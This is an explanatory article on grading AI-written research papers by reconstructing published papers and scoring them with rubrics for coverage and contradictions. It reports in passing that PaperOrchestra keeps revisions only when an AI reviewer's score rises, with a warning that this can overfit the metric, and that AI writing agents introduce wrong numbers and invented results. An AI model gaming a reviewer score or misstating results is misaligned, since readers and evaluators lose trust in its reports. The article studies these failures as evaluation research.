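# Grading AI-written scientific papers against a source paper with rubrics

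## AI-written papers and the problem of grading them

Grading against a source paper measures how well an AI system writes up research. An evaluator condenses a published, human-written paper (the source paper) into a small package of materials and has the system write a full paper from it, a task called reconstruction. The evaluator then compares the new paper with the source, usually using a rubric, which is a list of points the text must contain, each with its own score. In the fullest version of this method, *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo had AI systems reconstruct 51 recent papers and compared each result with its original.

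The method is needed because AI systems now write complete papers cheaply and in bulk, and the obvious way to grade them, asking another AI system for a review, has worked badly.

### How AI systems write a paper

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It responds to a prompt by writing a continuation, which lets it answer a question, summarise an article or draft a paragraph. A coding agent is software that lets such a model work on a folder of files. The model outputs a request to read a file, change it or run a command. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then selects its next step. The two agents that come up most in this literature are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both were designed for programming, but they can also produce papers, because a paper in LaTeX,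 the typesetting language of most technical fields, is a folder of text files that has to compile, like code.

The best-known paper-writing system is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist. At first, the system started from a code template that Sakana AI provided and produced ideas, experiments and full papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the whole pipeline. One of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). Workshops have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that the team later withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand.

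The clearest example of the writing process is Jr. AI Scientist, an earlier system from the Tokyo group, described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025). The system takes an existing paper and its code, devises and tests an improvement, and then has a coding agent write up the results. The agent receives a conference template, a file of instructions, the older paper's LaTeX source, the new code and automatic summaries of the experiments. It gathers references, writes the Method section, outlines the rest, drafts the whole paper, rewrites Related Work and checks its citations. The group had first tried generating the whole paper at once, but this made the Method section worse. After three rounds of feedback and revision, the agent gradually trims the paper to about eight pages.

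Newer systems need less scaffolding. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that, given an instruction document and two "skills", picks its own question and works on it through to a revised paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three off-the-shelf agents produce 117 computer-science papers for roughly $9 each. When papers are this cheap to produce, people won't be able to review them all by hand.

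### What AI reviewers can and cannot tell

Human experts remain the natural standard for grading. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had two papers' authors review AI agents' attempts at the same research and mark them on a six-point scale. One attempt got a 2 and the other a 1, and both reviewers complained that the prose hid what the agent had found. Reviews like these are informative, but they take time from the few people who know the work best.

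The cheap substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score a text. When the text is a paper and the prompt imitates a conference's review form, the judge is usually called an AI reviewer. Most AI reviewers grade holistically. They give the paper one overall score, perhaps with a few general scores for soundness or clarity, and have no list of what that particular paper should contain.

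One can test such a reviewer on papers that a conference has already accepted or rejected. Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, on 200 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted. On a ten-point scale, it scored the accepted papers 0.25 points higher on average than the rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. Part of the human gap arises because the conference used those scores to make its decisions, but 0.25 points is still small, and the AI reviewer's written comments favoured acceptance for 52% of the rejected papers. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 on this scale, between the rejected human papers (5.34) and the accepted ones (5.59), but those two averages are so close that a score between them is weak evidence of quality. When AI reviewers could also see the code and the logs, the scores of all three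 agents fell, Claude Code's by 0.85.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports less bleak results. On 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, all three language models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, though they could not distinguish the papers that earned a talk from those that earned a poster. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found no separation between accepted and rejected papers for Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, and only moderate agreement with human scores for GPT. A position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), cites repeated findings that AI reviewers inflate their scores. Overall, a good current model's scores seem to roughly track acceptance, but how closely depends a great deal on the model and the prompt.

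A worse difficulty with AI-written papers is that a manuscript can read well and be wrong. To test whether AI reviewers notice faulty reasoning, Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, took 133 accepted papers and had a language model break the logic of each at a chosen point, for instance by lowering a score in a table so that the conclusion no longer followed. For comparison, they made harmless edits, such as swapping American spelling for British. No AI reviewer they tried reacted significantly more to the broken logic than to the harmless edits. They used models of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, and a late-2026 model may well do better, so the result is more a warning about the method than a measurement of today's reviewers.

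In the reconstruction paper, Miyai and colleagues cite studies in which AI reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers with more severe fabrications. In their own preliminary experiments, an LLM judge without a rubric was poor at telling papers apart, which is consistent with the ICLR comparisons.

### Two verdicts on PaperOrchestra

In April 2026, Google presented PaperOrchestra, a system for writing papers. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PaperOrchestra*, started from 200 accepted papers, 100 from ICLR 2025 and 100 from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference. They had a language model reconstruct the notes that each paper's authors might have had before writing: an idea summary of about 590 words, without results, and an experiment log averaging about 1,530 words for CVPR papers and 2,390 for ICLR papers. The notes contain no author names, titles or citations.

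PaperOrchestra writes the paper in five steps from the notes and the conference's template and guidelines. One agent makes an outline. Two more then work in parallel. One makes the plots and diagrams, and the other works on the literature and drafts the Introduction and Related Work. A fourth agent writes the remaining sections, and a fifth revises the draft in response to simulated peer review.

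Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the reviewer from version 2 of The AI Scientist, graded the resulting papers and the originals. Each table cell gives PaperOrchestra's average first and the originals' second. Overall scores run from 1 to 10 and clarity scores from 1 to 4.

| AI reviewer | Conference | Overall | Clarity | Simulated acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer | CVPR | 6.93 / 7.07 | 3.75 / 3.54 | 84% / 86% |
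| ScholarPeer | ICLR | 7.03 / 7.48 | 3.65 / 3.76 | 81% / 94% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | CVPR | 5.12 / 5.95 | 3.40 / 3.44 | 48% / 71% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | ICLR | 4.10 / 5.81 | 2.82 / 3.41 | 22% / 63% |

PaperOrchestra, an AI system, wrote CVPR papers from notes that ScholarPeer rated nearly as good as the published ones, and clearer. The AI Scientist-v2 reviewer scored the same papers 0.83 points below the published ones, about six times the gap ScholarPeer found. These scores can't show which reviewer is right. ScholarPeer's near tie might mean that PaperOrchestra writes very well, or that ScholarPeer can hardly tell the papers apart. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because ScholarPeer would also have accepted 71% of the CVPR papers generated from a single prompt, which takes about three minutes. The stricter reviewer's judgments are also questionable, since it would have rejected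 29% of the original papers, all of which CVPR had accepted. Neither reviewer's score shows what a paper left out or got wrong.

The comparison also makes PaperOrchestra look slightly better than it is. For these trials, Song and colleagues supplied the original papers' figures so that systems unable to draw diagrams could compete on equal terms, but those figures sometimes contain results missing from the notes. As a partial check, eleven AI researchers compared papers in pairs. They rated PaperOrchestra's literature reviews as good as or better than those in the human originals 43% of the time.

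There is some circularity here as well, because PaperOrchestra uses another AI reviewer, AgentReview, both to choose revisions and to measure their effect. Its last agent keeps a revision only if AgentReview's overall score rises, or stays level with no net loss on the component scores. This loop raised AgentReview's simulated acceptance rate by 19 points for CVPR and 22 for ICLR. However, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AgentReview's scores did not separate accepted papers from rejected ones, and tentatively attributed its lack of high scores to an instruction that reserves 7 and above for exceptional work. *The Agentic Scientist* warns that AI reviewer scores could be overfit like any other metric, and revising drafts to raise one reviewer's score is an obvious way for that to happen.

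### Rebuilding a known paper

The alternative is to give the grader something definite to check against. *Into the Unknown* (2026) observes that benchmarks for research agents commonly grade against an anchor, which exists because a human has already done the work. In reconstruction, the anchor is the source paper.

Miyai and colleagues first have GPT-5 read the source paper and write a research overview, which the writing agent will receive instead of the paper. The overview has fixed headings, which for a paper about a new method are motivation, key insight, method, results, contributions and takeaway. The average length is 463 words, and the researchers check by hand that the overviews contain enough information to rebuild the paper. EgoLife, for example, is a CVPR 2025 paper on an AI assistant in camera glasses, for which six people shared a house and recorded themselves for a week. Its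 overview has two sentences on why existing video collections fall short, describes the data and the parts of the system, and lists headline results, such as a rise in accuracy from 25.0 to 35.4 on questions that require looking back more than a day.

Along with the overview, the agent gets the paper's figures and the LaTeX source of its tables, with captions cut to a few words. It also gets the original bibliography, to which the researchers add each work's abstract so that the agent can see what it is citing. If the source paper has public code, the agent gets that too, with any abstract or introduction removed from the readme. The last input is a template containing only the source paper's section headings. Papers organize their material so differently that comparing them section by section would be hard if the agent chose its own headings.

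The agent then fills in the template, fixes any LaTeX errors reported to it, and lengthens or shortens the text to meet the page limit. The researchers deliberately kept this stage simple. They adapted the writing prompt from Jr. AI Scientist, which includes a warning that the overview is a preliminary hypothesis and may not match the experiments. That warning makes sense for a system that does its own research, but it is odd here because the overview summarizes a finished paper. Once the agent's paper is complete, a rubric measures how much of the source paper it covers, and a separate check counts the claims that contradict the source.

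The researchers picked the 51 source papers in PaperWrite-Bench by hand. Of these, 32 propose a method, 12 introduce a benchmark and 7 do both. Machine-learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI) published 21 of them, and computer-vision conferences published another 21, including 16 at CVPR 2025. Another 5 come from multimedia conferences and 4 from natural language processing conferences. The benchmark therefore covers recent AI research, with a strong tilt towards images and video, and does not test how well an agent would write up chemistry or economics. All the papers date from 2025 or later. Song and colleagues concede that their source papers may have been in a language model's training data, and the same risk applies here.

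The reconstruction design isolates writing. When a system does everything from idea to manuscript, the grader has trouble telling whether a weak paper comes from a poor idea or poor execution. In reconstruction, the idea has already passed peer review and the experiments are finished, so if the text reports a result that conflicts with the table in the agent's own folder, the fault lies in the writing.

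Reconstruction leaves much of research untested. The agent runs no experiments, draws no figures and does not even choose its section headings. It also does not search for literature, because the researchers regard collecting references as a separate research problem, whereas PaperOrchestra has to find its own references. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It hides the target paper, gives the agent related literature and raw data, and grades how far the agent gets towards the published findings. A system that does very well at reconstruction could still fail completely on ResearchClawBench.

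Even when a test covers only writing, its difficulty and the meaning of its scores depend partly on how much information the model is given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, cite CiteBench, an older test in which models write citation passages from supplied papers. Some of its target passages contain facts that the model never received, so some errors result from missing information rather than poor writing. The hand check on the overviews reduces this risk in PaperWrite-Bench, but 463 words can't cover a whole paper, and the tables and code won't always supply what is missing. When Miyai and colleagues replaced the usual overview with one averaging 1,492 words in a trial on 12 of the papers, the agents covered more of the source papers and contradicted them less often.

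## What faithfulness to a source paper means

Faithfulness depends on how much of the source a generated paper includes and how far the paper's own claims agree with the source. Both matter because a paper can cover its source thoroughly and still contradict it. They correspond to recall and precision in search engines, where recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds and precision is the share of found items that are relevant.

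### Coverage and agreement

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define both sides for long answers from language models. They break the reference material into facts and the answer into claims, and then calculate:

- recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts
- precision = claims that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

They also define a weighted recall, which adds up the facts' importance scores instead of counting the facts, so missing a central fact lowers the score more than missing a minor one.

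Miyai and colleagues measure coverage and agreement differently. An LLM judge scores each rubric element from 1 (absent) to 5 (complete, with correct details), and the coverage score is the average. They measure agreement by counting contradictions. A language model labels every checkable claim as supported, neutral or contradictory, and the main count includes only major contradictions, such as wrong numbers or invented results. A neutral claim, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, is not penalized, but it would lower precision in Jafari and colleagues' formula because it stays in the denominator.

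Suppose a source paper describes a program that finds cracks in photographs of bridges, and its rubric has ten elements. Text A has three sentences, which correctly cover three elements. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 30%. Text B covers all ten elements and makes 40 claims. The source supports 30 of these, doesn't address 4 and contradicts 6. The contradicted claims are about details the rubric doesn't list, such as the camera and the training time. Text B's precision is 75% and its recall is 100%. It gives a much better idea of the study than Text A does, but a reader can't rely on every sentence.

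Counting contradictions without dividing by the number of claims favors vague papers. Page limits keep reconstructed papers to similar lengths, but a vague paper still makes fewer checkable claims than a specific one, so it has fewer chances to contradict the source.

Real reconstructions can also cover more of the source paper while contradicting it more often. Miyai and colleagues print two reconstructions of PINO, a 2025 paper on generating the movements of groups of people. Claude Code's version has a higher coverage score than Codex's (3.95 against 3.67) but also more major contradictions (13 against 3). One of Claude Code's errors was to give 50 optimisation steps where the source has 100.

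Miyai and colleagues call this a trade-off between two orthogonal dimensions, which is a little too strong. When Codex moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, its average coverage rose from 3.26 to 3.59 and its major contradictions fell from 10.2 to 3.0 per paper, so a better model can improve on both. The two scores also overlap. A coverage score of 5 requires correct details, so one wrong number can lower coverage as well as add a contradiction.

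### History: from summaries to atomic facts

The distinction comes from research on automatic summarisation. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) already treated faithfulness as a problem for summarisers, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated it from truth in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In their opening example, a model's summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016. The year is right but does not appear in the news article, so the detail is factual but not faithful.

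Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. They called any unsupported material a hallucination, which was intrinsic if it misrepresented the article and extrinsic if it added information from outside it. These categories are roughly earlier versions of the contradictory and neutral labels. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, mostly because the journalists had added background. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true, whereas over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. Those systems are long obsolete, but the journalists' result still shows that a test that penalizes every unsupported statement would also fail good human writing.

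A summariser can always pass a test of whether the article supports its summary by copying the article's first sentence. In the same paper, Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the summary with a reference summary.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked individual facts instead of whole sentences, because a single sentence often mixes right and wrong. They broke biographies into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. This score measures agreement with a chosen source rather than truth in general, and reconstruction treats the source paper the same way. As Min and colleagues acknowledge, FActScore gives every fact equal weight and ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

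Later researchers also measured recall. Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly small models and concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and for a general set of long answers, but on LongFact, a set of factual prompts, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers on LongFact and had both the highest recall (44%) and the lowest precision (29%).

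### Truth, prose, wording and reproducibility

Faithfulness does not guarantee truth. A faithful reconstruction of a mistaken paper repeats its mistakes.

Faithfulness is also separate from good writing. Miyai and colleagues confusingly call their coverage score "presentation", though their rubric elements mostly concern content, so a clumsy list of the right facts could score well. When human reviewers disagreed with the rubric, the researchers often attributed the disagreement to biases such as a preference for conciseness, but most editors would count conciseness as part of good writing.

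Word overlap is a poor measure of either side. ROUGE, the standard overlap measure in summarisation, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary that called the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and wrongly said he had been elected mayor, but still scored 45.7 out of 100 for shared words. Across their data, ROUGE's correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was at most 0.20, compared with 0.43 for a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Zhang and colleagues report that keyword overlap also aligned poorly with human judgments of factuality in SciIG, a benchmark for writing paper introductions.

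Reproducibility means that other people can rerun a paper's experiments and get the same results. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in research, observes that public code sometimes lacks processing steps used to produce the published results. An agent could perfectly reconstruct a paper with this problem without making its experiments any easier to repeat. PaperBench and similar benchmarks test replication directly.

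### Hard cases

Each check's results depend on the material it is given. In Miyai and colleagues' design, the rubric judge receives one generated section and its rubric elements, but not the source text. The contradiction check compares each generated section with the whole source paper. A coding agent then re-examines the flagged claims with access to the source's code, tables and figures as well. Both checks skip the Conclusion.

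Page limits push implementation details out of papers, so the code often contains true details that the paper lacks. Including one doesn't change the coverage score, because the rubric comes from the paper, and the contradiction check should label it neutral. Grading is harder when the code and the paper disagree. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of such mismatches, attributes some to code updates that never reached the manuscript and others to simplifications made for readability. If the writer follows the code, the check's first pass should flag the claim. The second pass is harder to predict, because its instructions define a contradiction as a conflict with the paper but also direct the agent to the code for implementation details.

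A writer who corrects an error in the source can score worse on both measures. If the source gives 8,000 photographs and the true number is 800, the corrected figure won't match any rubric element that contains the number, and the check will flag it as a major contradiction. The agent might clear the claim if a table in the source has the right number. Otherwise the penalty stands, which is consistent with the definition of faithfulness, although a correction shouldn't be called a "hallucination".

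In a similar case involving PINO, Claude Code described InterControl, an earlier motion generator, as using "zero-shot" guidance, meaning guidance without training on the task at hand. The check flagged this because the source paper describes InterControl as guidance based on ControlNet, an add-on for steering generators. The description departs from the source paper, but it is probably true, since the title of the InterControl paper includes "zero-shot".

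Correct numbers in a reversed comparison are more dangerous. In EgoLife, adding a retrieval system raised accuracy from 25.0 to 35.4. Suppose a generated paper claims that retrieval lowered accuracy from 35.4 to 25.0. One of EgoLife's rubric elements requires "the main benchmark comparison outcome" but doesn't state the outcome. A judge with only that element and the generated text can't detect the reversal and may award full marks. The contradiction check has access to the source and should report a major contradiction.

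Even that check can fail if it splits the text too finely, because "one system reached 35.4" is true by itself. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) reports a related weakness, using true statements from stories rearranged to imply false causes. FActScore scored 50.5 at telling these texts from accurate ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The same language model scored 64.2 when it judged each text as a whole.

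The two measures are weakest on omitted limitations. According to the longer overview of EgoLife, adapting the model to the first day's recordings improves its accuracy but can make it confuse people who wear similar colours. The standard overview includes only the improvement, so an agent working from it would probably leave out the drawback. This omission lowers coverage only if the rubric has an element for the limitation, and the instructions for extracting elements mention datasets, baselines and results but not limitations. The contradiction check has no false claim to find. At most, it might label the claim of improved accuracy an overly strong generalisation, which counts as minor and is excluded from the main total.

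Such an omission can still mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among language models, warns that when caveats and constraints are lost, the surviving facts can mislead even if much of the content remains. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), on evaluating summaries, includes missing qualifications among the problems that make a sentence hard to label as faithful or unfaithful.

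Moving a point to another section can lower the coverage score without contradicting the source. If the source describes its training data under Method and the generated paper does so under Experiments, the Method element can score 1 even though the information is there, because coverage is scored by section. The contradiction check compares claims with the whole source, so it should find this one supported. But placement sometimes carries meaning. The check on PINO flagged Claude Code for discussing a model called ActFormer under multi-person rather than single-person motion, and that grouping is a claim about what ActFormer does.

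### Where authorial choice begins

Two authors can describe the same study accurately and still differ in what they emphasise. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) account for this difference in GREP, a system for evaluating related-work sections. GREP has hard constraints, which any valid section must meet, and soft constraints, which reflect one author's preferences.

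The hard constraints are that the section cites all the supplied papers and no invented ones, that each citation sentence agrees with the paper it cites, and that the section somewhere explains how the new work differs from earlier work, which the researchers call positioning. The soft constraints cover the section's length, the share of text given to each cited paper, and whether positioning appears in every paragraph or at the end. GREP takes its targets for the soft constraints from the human-written section. Şahinuç and colleagues treat that section as a sample of one expert's preferences rather than the best possible output, so they would accept other targets for an author with different preferences.

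GREP's test of faithfulness is stricter than Miyai and colleagues' contradiction check because it has no neutral category, and one unsupported statement is enough to fail a citation. This suits a sentence that only reports another paper's work, but it would be too harsh for an Introduction, where authors normally add general background. In the main test of four models, the best, o3-mini, had every citation right in only 20% of its first drafts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 20% is a share of whole sections, not of citations, and that some failures came from citation formats the software couldn't parse. The more accurate version of GREP matched human experts' judgments of faithfulness 78% of the time in natural language processing and 72% in computer vision.

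In reconstruction, the datasets, numbers, method steps and limits on the findings are hard. Order, emphasis and length are mostly soft, since a published paper is only one good way to report a study. Miyai and colleagues' rubrics do not follow this division. Their extraction prompt covers structural components as well as facts, and it lists "paper structure" among the things to extract from an Introduction. A generated Introduction could therefore lose coverage for skipping the usual paragraph on what each section contains, even if it omits nothing about the research.

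## Extracting checkable elements from each section

To make their rubrics, Miyai and colleagues sort each paper's sections into common categories, have GPT-5.4 draft elements for each category, and then correct the drafts by hand.

### Matching the sections

Papers divide their material in very different ways, so the software first assigns every section of the source paper and the generated paper to one of seven categories: Abstract, Introduction, Related Work, Method, Benchmark Construction, Experiment or Conclusion.

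Keyword rules categorize sections with obvious headings. Sections with "Preliminary" in the heading go under Method, and those with "ablation studies" (tests that remove part of a system to see how much it mattered) go under Experiment. If no rule applies, a language model categorizes the section from its heading and content. The software then merges sections in the same category, so the separate Preliminaries and Method sections in Claude Code's version of PINO would become one Method text. The contradiction check uses the same categories.

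The agent writes under the source paper's headings, so the keyword rules should sort both papers' sections identically. The language model is less predictable because it also reads the content, which differs between the two papers. For example, the heading of EgoLife's fourth section, "EgoButler: Agentic Egocentric Life Assistant", has no obvious keyword, and the finished rubric treats the section as Method. If the model put the generated version under Experiment, the judge would look for the Method elements in the wrong text and mark them absent.

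Conclusions have their own category but are not scored. This is mostly sensible, because a conclusion repeats what came before, but many authors also put their limitations there. Miyai and colleagues do this in their final section, "Conclusion, Limitations and Future Work", so a rubric made from their paper would probably contain none of its limitations.

### Drafting the elements

GPT-5.4 extracts elements from one section at a time. The prompt instructs it to act as an expert reviewer and list the elements a generated version must include to count as faithful, with 5 to 15 per section depending on length and complexity. Each element has a name, a description, an importance label and evidence, which is a short quotation from the source or a pointer to the relevant passage. The prompt also lists what to look for in most kinds of section.

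| Section | What the prompt asks for | Average number of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | core problem, approach, key results | 10.3 |
| Introduction | motivation, research gap, overview of the approach, contributions, paper structure | 13.3 |
| Related Work | main research areas, differences from earlier work | 12.6 |
| Method | major components, key equations, design choices and reasons for them, training procedure | 14.2 |
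| Benchmark Construction | nothing specific | 14.6 |
| Experiment | datasets, baselines, metrics, main results, ablations, key findings | 14.3 |

The gap for Benchmark Construction is odd because Miyai and colleagues had already written suitable guidance in their prompt for making the research overview of a benchmark paper. That prompt covers data sources, filtering, the annotation procedure, the number and qualifications of annotators, their level of agreement, and quality control. Copying that list into the rubric prompt would be an easy improvement.

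Several averages are close to the limit of 15, which suggests that many sections reach it (unless the averages also include figures and tables, which the judge scores separately). A Method section can run to several pages, yet it has only about 40% more elements than the one-paragraph abstract. An abstract element may therefore correspond to a single phrase, while each Method element has to cover several paragraphs unless some are left out. A main result can appear in the Abstract, Introduction and Experiment lists and so count three times, while a training setting might not count at all.

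After GPT-5.4 drafts the rubric, Miyai and colleagues review it and refine it where necessary. They can correct a misread number, but because they didn't write the source papers, they may not know which details a specialist would consider essential. The evidence field helps them find the passage each element is based on. The judge's prompt includes only the element's name, importance label and description, so a detail that appears only in the evidence field can't affect the score.

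### From a passage to an element

*EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins its dataset section by explaining how the data were collected. Six volunteers lived for seven days in a custom-designed house, the EgoHouse. Each wore Meta Aria glasses, which recorded video and other signals from the wearer's point of view. Fifteen GoPro cameras filmed the volunteers from other angles, and millimetre-wave radars recorded where they were and how they moved.

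The section, headed "The EgoLife Dataset & Benchmark", falls under Benchmark Construction. One of the finished elements for this category is named "Seven-day multimodal data collection in EgoHouse with six participants" and labeled "high" importance. According to its description, the section must state that the benchmark comes from a week-long recording of six volunteers who lived in a custom environment with several kinds of sensor.

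The element includes the duration, the number of volunteers and the setting. It leaves out the make of the glasses, the number of cameras and the radars, although other elements may cover those. Because the element gives the number of volunteers, a judge without the source paper can still tell that "eight volunteers" is wrong.

Judges could interpret this element differently. Its name includes "EgoHouse" but its description has only "a custom environment", so they might disagree about a text that never names the house. They might also disagree about whether video with sound counts as "multimodal sensing" or whether the text must mention the radars. The element also combines at least four facts. That is tolerable on a five-point scale, where a text with three of them can earn partial credit, but a judge limited to yes or no would have to either fail the text or ignore what is missing.

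Extracting elements section by section also brings the source's inconsistencies into the rubric. EgoLife's abstract describes a 300-hour dataset, but its tables give 266 hours, which is how much footage Yang and colleagues retained. The research overview mentions only the 266 hours. If an element for the abstract required 300 hours, an agent that used the more precise figure in its abstract would lose marks.

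### What makes an element checkable

An element is checkable if two careful readers of the generated section would agree on whether the section contains it. Each element should cover a single point that readers can check from that section alone. It should also be specific to the source paper, since almost any paper could satisfy "the section describes the experiments".

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) test whether language models can turn a research idea into a research plan. Their prompt for writing rubrics includes pairs of poor and better questions about a paper on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safety guardrails. One poor question is whether the plan analyses the effect of model scale and attack type on the "jailbreak tax". They split it in two, because a plan might analyse only one of these effects, and replace the paper's own term with "performance".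 From another poor question they delete the phrase "legitimate QA pairs", which is unclear to anyone who has not read the paper.

Miyai and colleagues print six of their EgoLife elements, and at least three would benefit from similar editing. The Experiment element requires "the unified comparison protocol via EgoButler and the main benchmark comparison outcome". These are two separate points, and the element doesn't state the outcome. EgoGPT, the model that Yang and colleagues trained to describe video clips, in fact finished slightly behind two commercial models on their benchmark, EgoLifeQA. Two better elements would be:

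- The section states that GPT-4o writes the final answers for all the captioning models, to keep the comparison fair.
- The section reports that EgoGPT, after tuning on the first day's recordings, averaged 36.0% on EgoLifeQA, just below GPT-4o (36.2%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (36.9%).

A text that put EgoGPT in first place would now clearly fail the second of these.

The Introduction element has a different problem because it requires the section to "open with" a vision of an AI assistant in daily life. EgoLife opens that way, but the order is the author's choice. A fairer version would be "The introduction describes the goal of an AI assistant that gives personalized, long-term help in daily life".

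The generated Related Work section has to place EgoLife in the "broader history" of egocentric datasets (those filmed from the wearer's viewpoint), starting with early collections. Almost any list of old datasets might meet this requirement. The element could instead use a specific point from the source: "The section notes that early egocentric datasets (e.g. ADL, Charades-Ego, EGTEA Gaze+) were limited in scale." The brackets follow a convention from Huang and colleagues, whose judge treats bracketed items as examples and accepts suitable alternatives.

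### How other benchmarks divide the work

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, splits its requirements much more finely. Agents receive a machine-learning paper and must replicate its results by writing and running their own code. The rubric is a weighted tree that starts from a general requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into smaller ones. The rubric writers stop dividing when they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in under 15 minutes.

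One of the 20 papers is about FRE, a method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. Its rubric narrows from the whole paper to the methods, then to FRE's architecture, its encoder-decoder network and finally the encoder. A requirement at the lowest level leaves an expert very little to interpret, because it specifies that the encoder must sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

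PaperBench's 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these bottom-level requirements, or about 416 per paper. Under Miyai and colleagues' averages, a paper with all six scored sections would have about 79 elements. These counts can be a poor measure of how many ideas a paper contains. PaperBench's smallest rubric has 69 bottom-level requirements and its largest has 1,963, but 1,815 of those 1,963 only check whether the code has carried out particular runs.

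The tree's more useful feature is its rule that a submission meeting all the smaller requirements under a larger one must also meet the larger one. Anyone dividing a requirement therefore has to consider whether the parts cover all of it. The reconstruction prompt only requires key elements, and 15 good elements can still miss an important part of a long section.

Being this thorough took several weeks per paper. Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric and then revised it with one of the paper's authors. Starace and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 struggled to write reliable rubrics by themselves. They also note that requirements do not need to be divided as finely when the judge is more reliable. This makes the shorter lists used for reconstruction easier to defend, since checking whether a passage mentions something is usually simpler than checking whether code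 implements it correctly.

Idea2Plan uses a language model to turn a paper's abstract into a short research idea that leaves out the results and the names of methods and datasets. The model also extracts a reference plan from the full paper, and the rubric is generated from that plan. The rubric has yes/no questions in five sections: introduction; key literature; methods; initial experimental design; and resources, compliance and ethics. A section's score is the share of its questions that get a yes, and a graded plan's score is the average of its five section scores.

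Many plans could suit the same idea, so the Idea2Plan prompt forbids questions about anything unique to the reference plan. For example, a question about the literature must accept either a named paper or similar work on the same topic. Reconstructing a paper needs almost the opposite rule. The seven days and six volunteers are unique to EgoLife, and a reconstruction that left them out would be poor. A good question for Idea2Plan could therefore be too loose for PaperWrite-Bench.

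Fixed sections can also produce questions that the source paper cannot answer. Huang and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score by having a model write the plan from the original paper. On papers from ICML 2026, these plans satisfied 98.7% of the questions on methods but only 51.7% of those on resources and ethics. GPT-5.5 working in Codex, without the original papers, reached 70.0% on resources and ethics. The most likely explanation is that the rubrics contain general questions about costs and ethics that many of the papers never discuss. The reconstruction prompt's minimum of five elements per section could cause similar padding for very short sections.

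### Whether the overview gives the answers away

Even a precise element tests little if the writer already has the answer. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for research plans, in a method that turns papers into questions and grading criteria for training language models. If a question and its criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can score well by rewording the question.

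A model summarises each paper under four headings: research goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes only from the goal and background, and the reference answer only from the method and experimental design, without numerical results. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drafts ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and answer together. The pipeline then merges the two lists, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by importance and keeps the top ten. A plan either meets or fails each criterion.

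Wang and colleagues then measure leakage by showing DeepSeek-V4-Flash a question with its criteria and asking which criteria follow directly from the question. The rate was 3.7% for PaperGym's training set, compared with 31.3% and 34.1% for two versions of ResearchPlanGen, an earlier collection of research-planning tasks. An answer that only rewords a PaperGym question should therefore score almost nothing. The exact figure deserves some caution because the same model drafted PaperGym's criteria, half of them from the question alone. The rate may be low because the ranking removes the obvious criteria, or because the model interprets "directly" narrowly.

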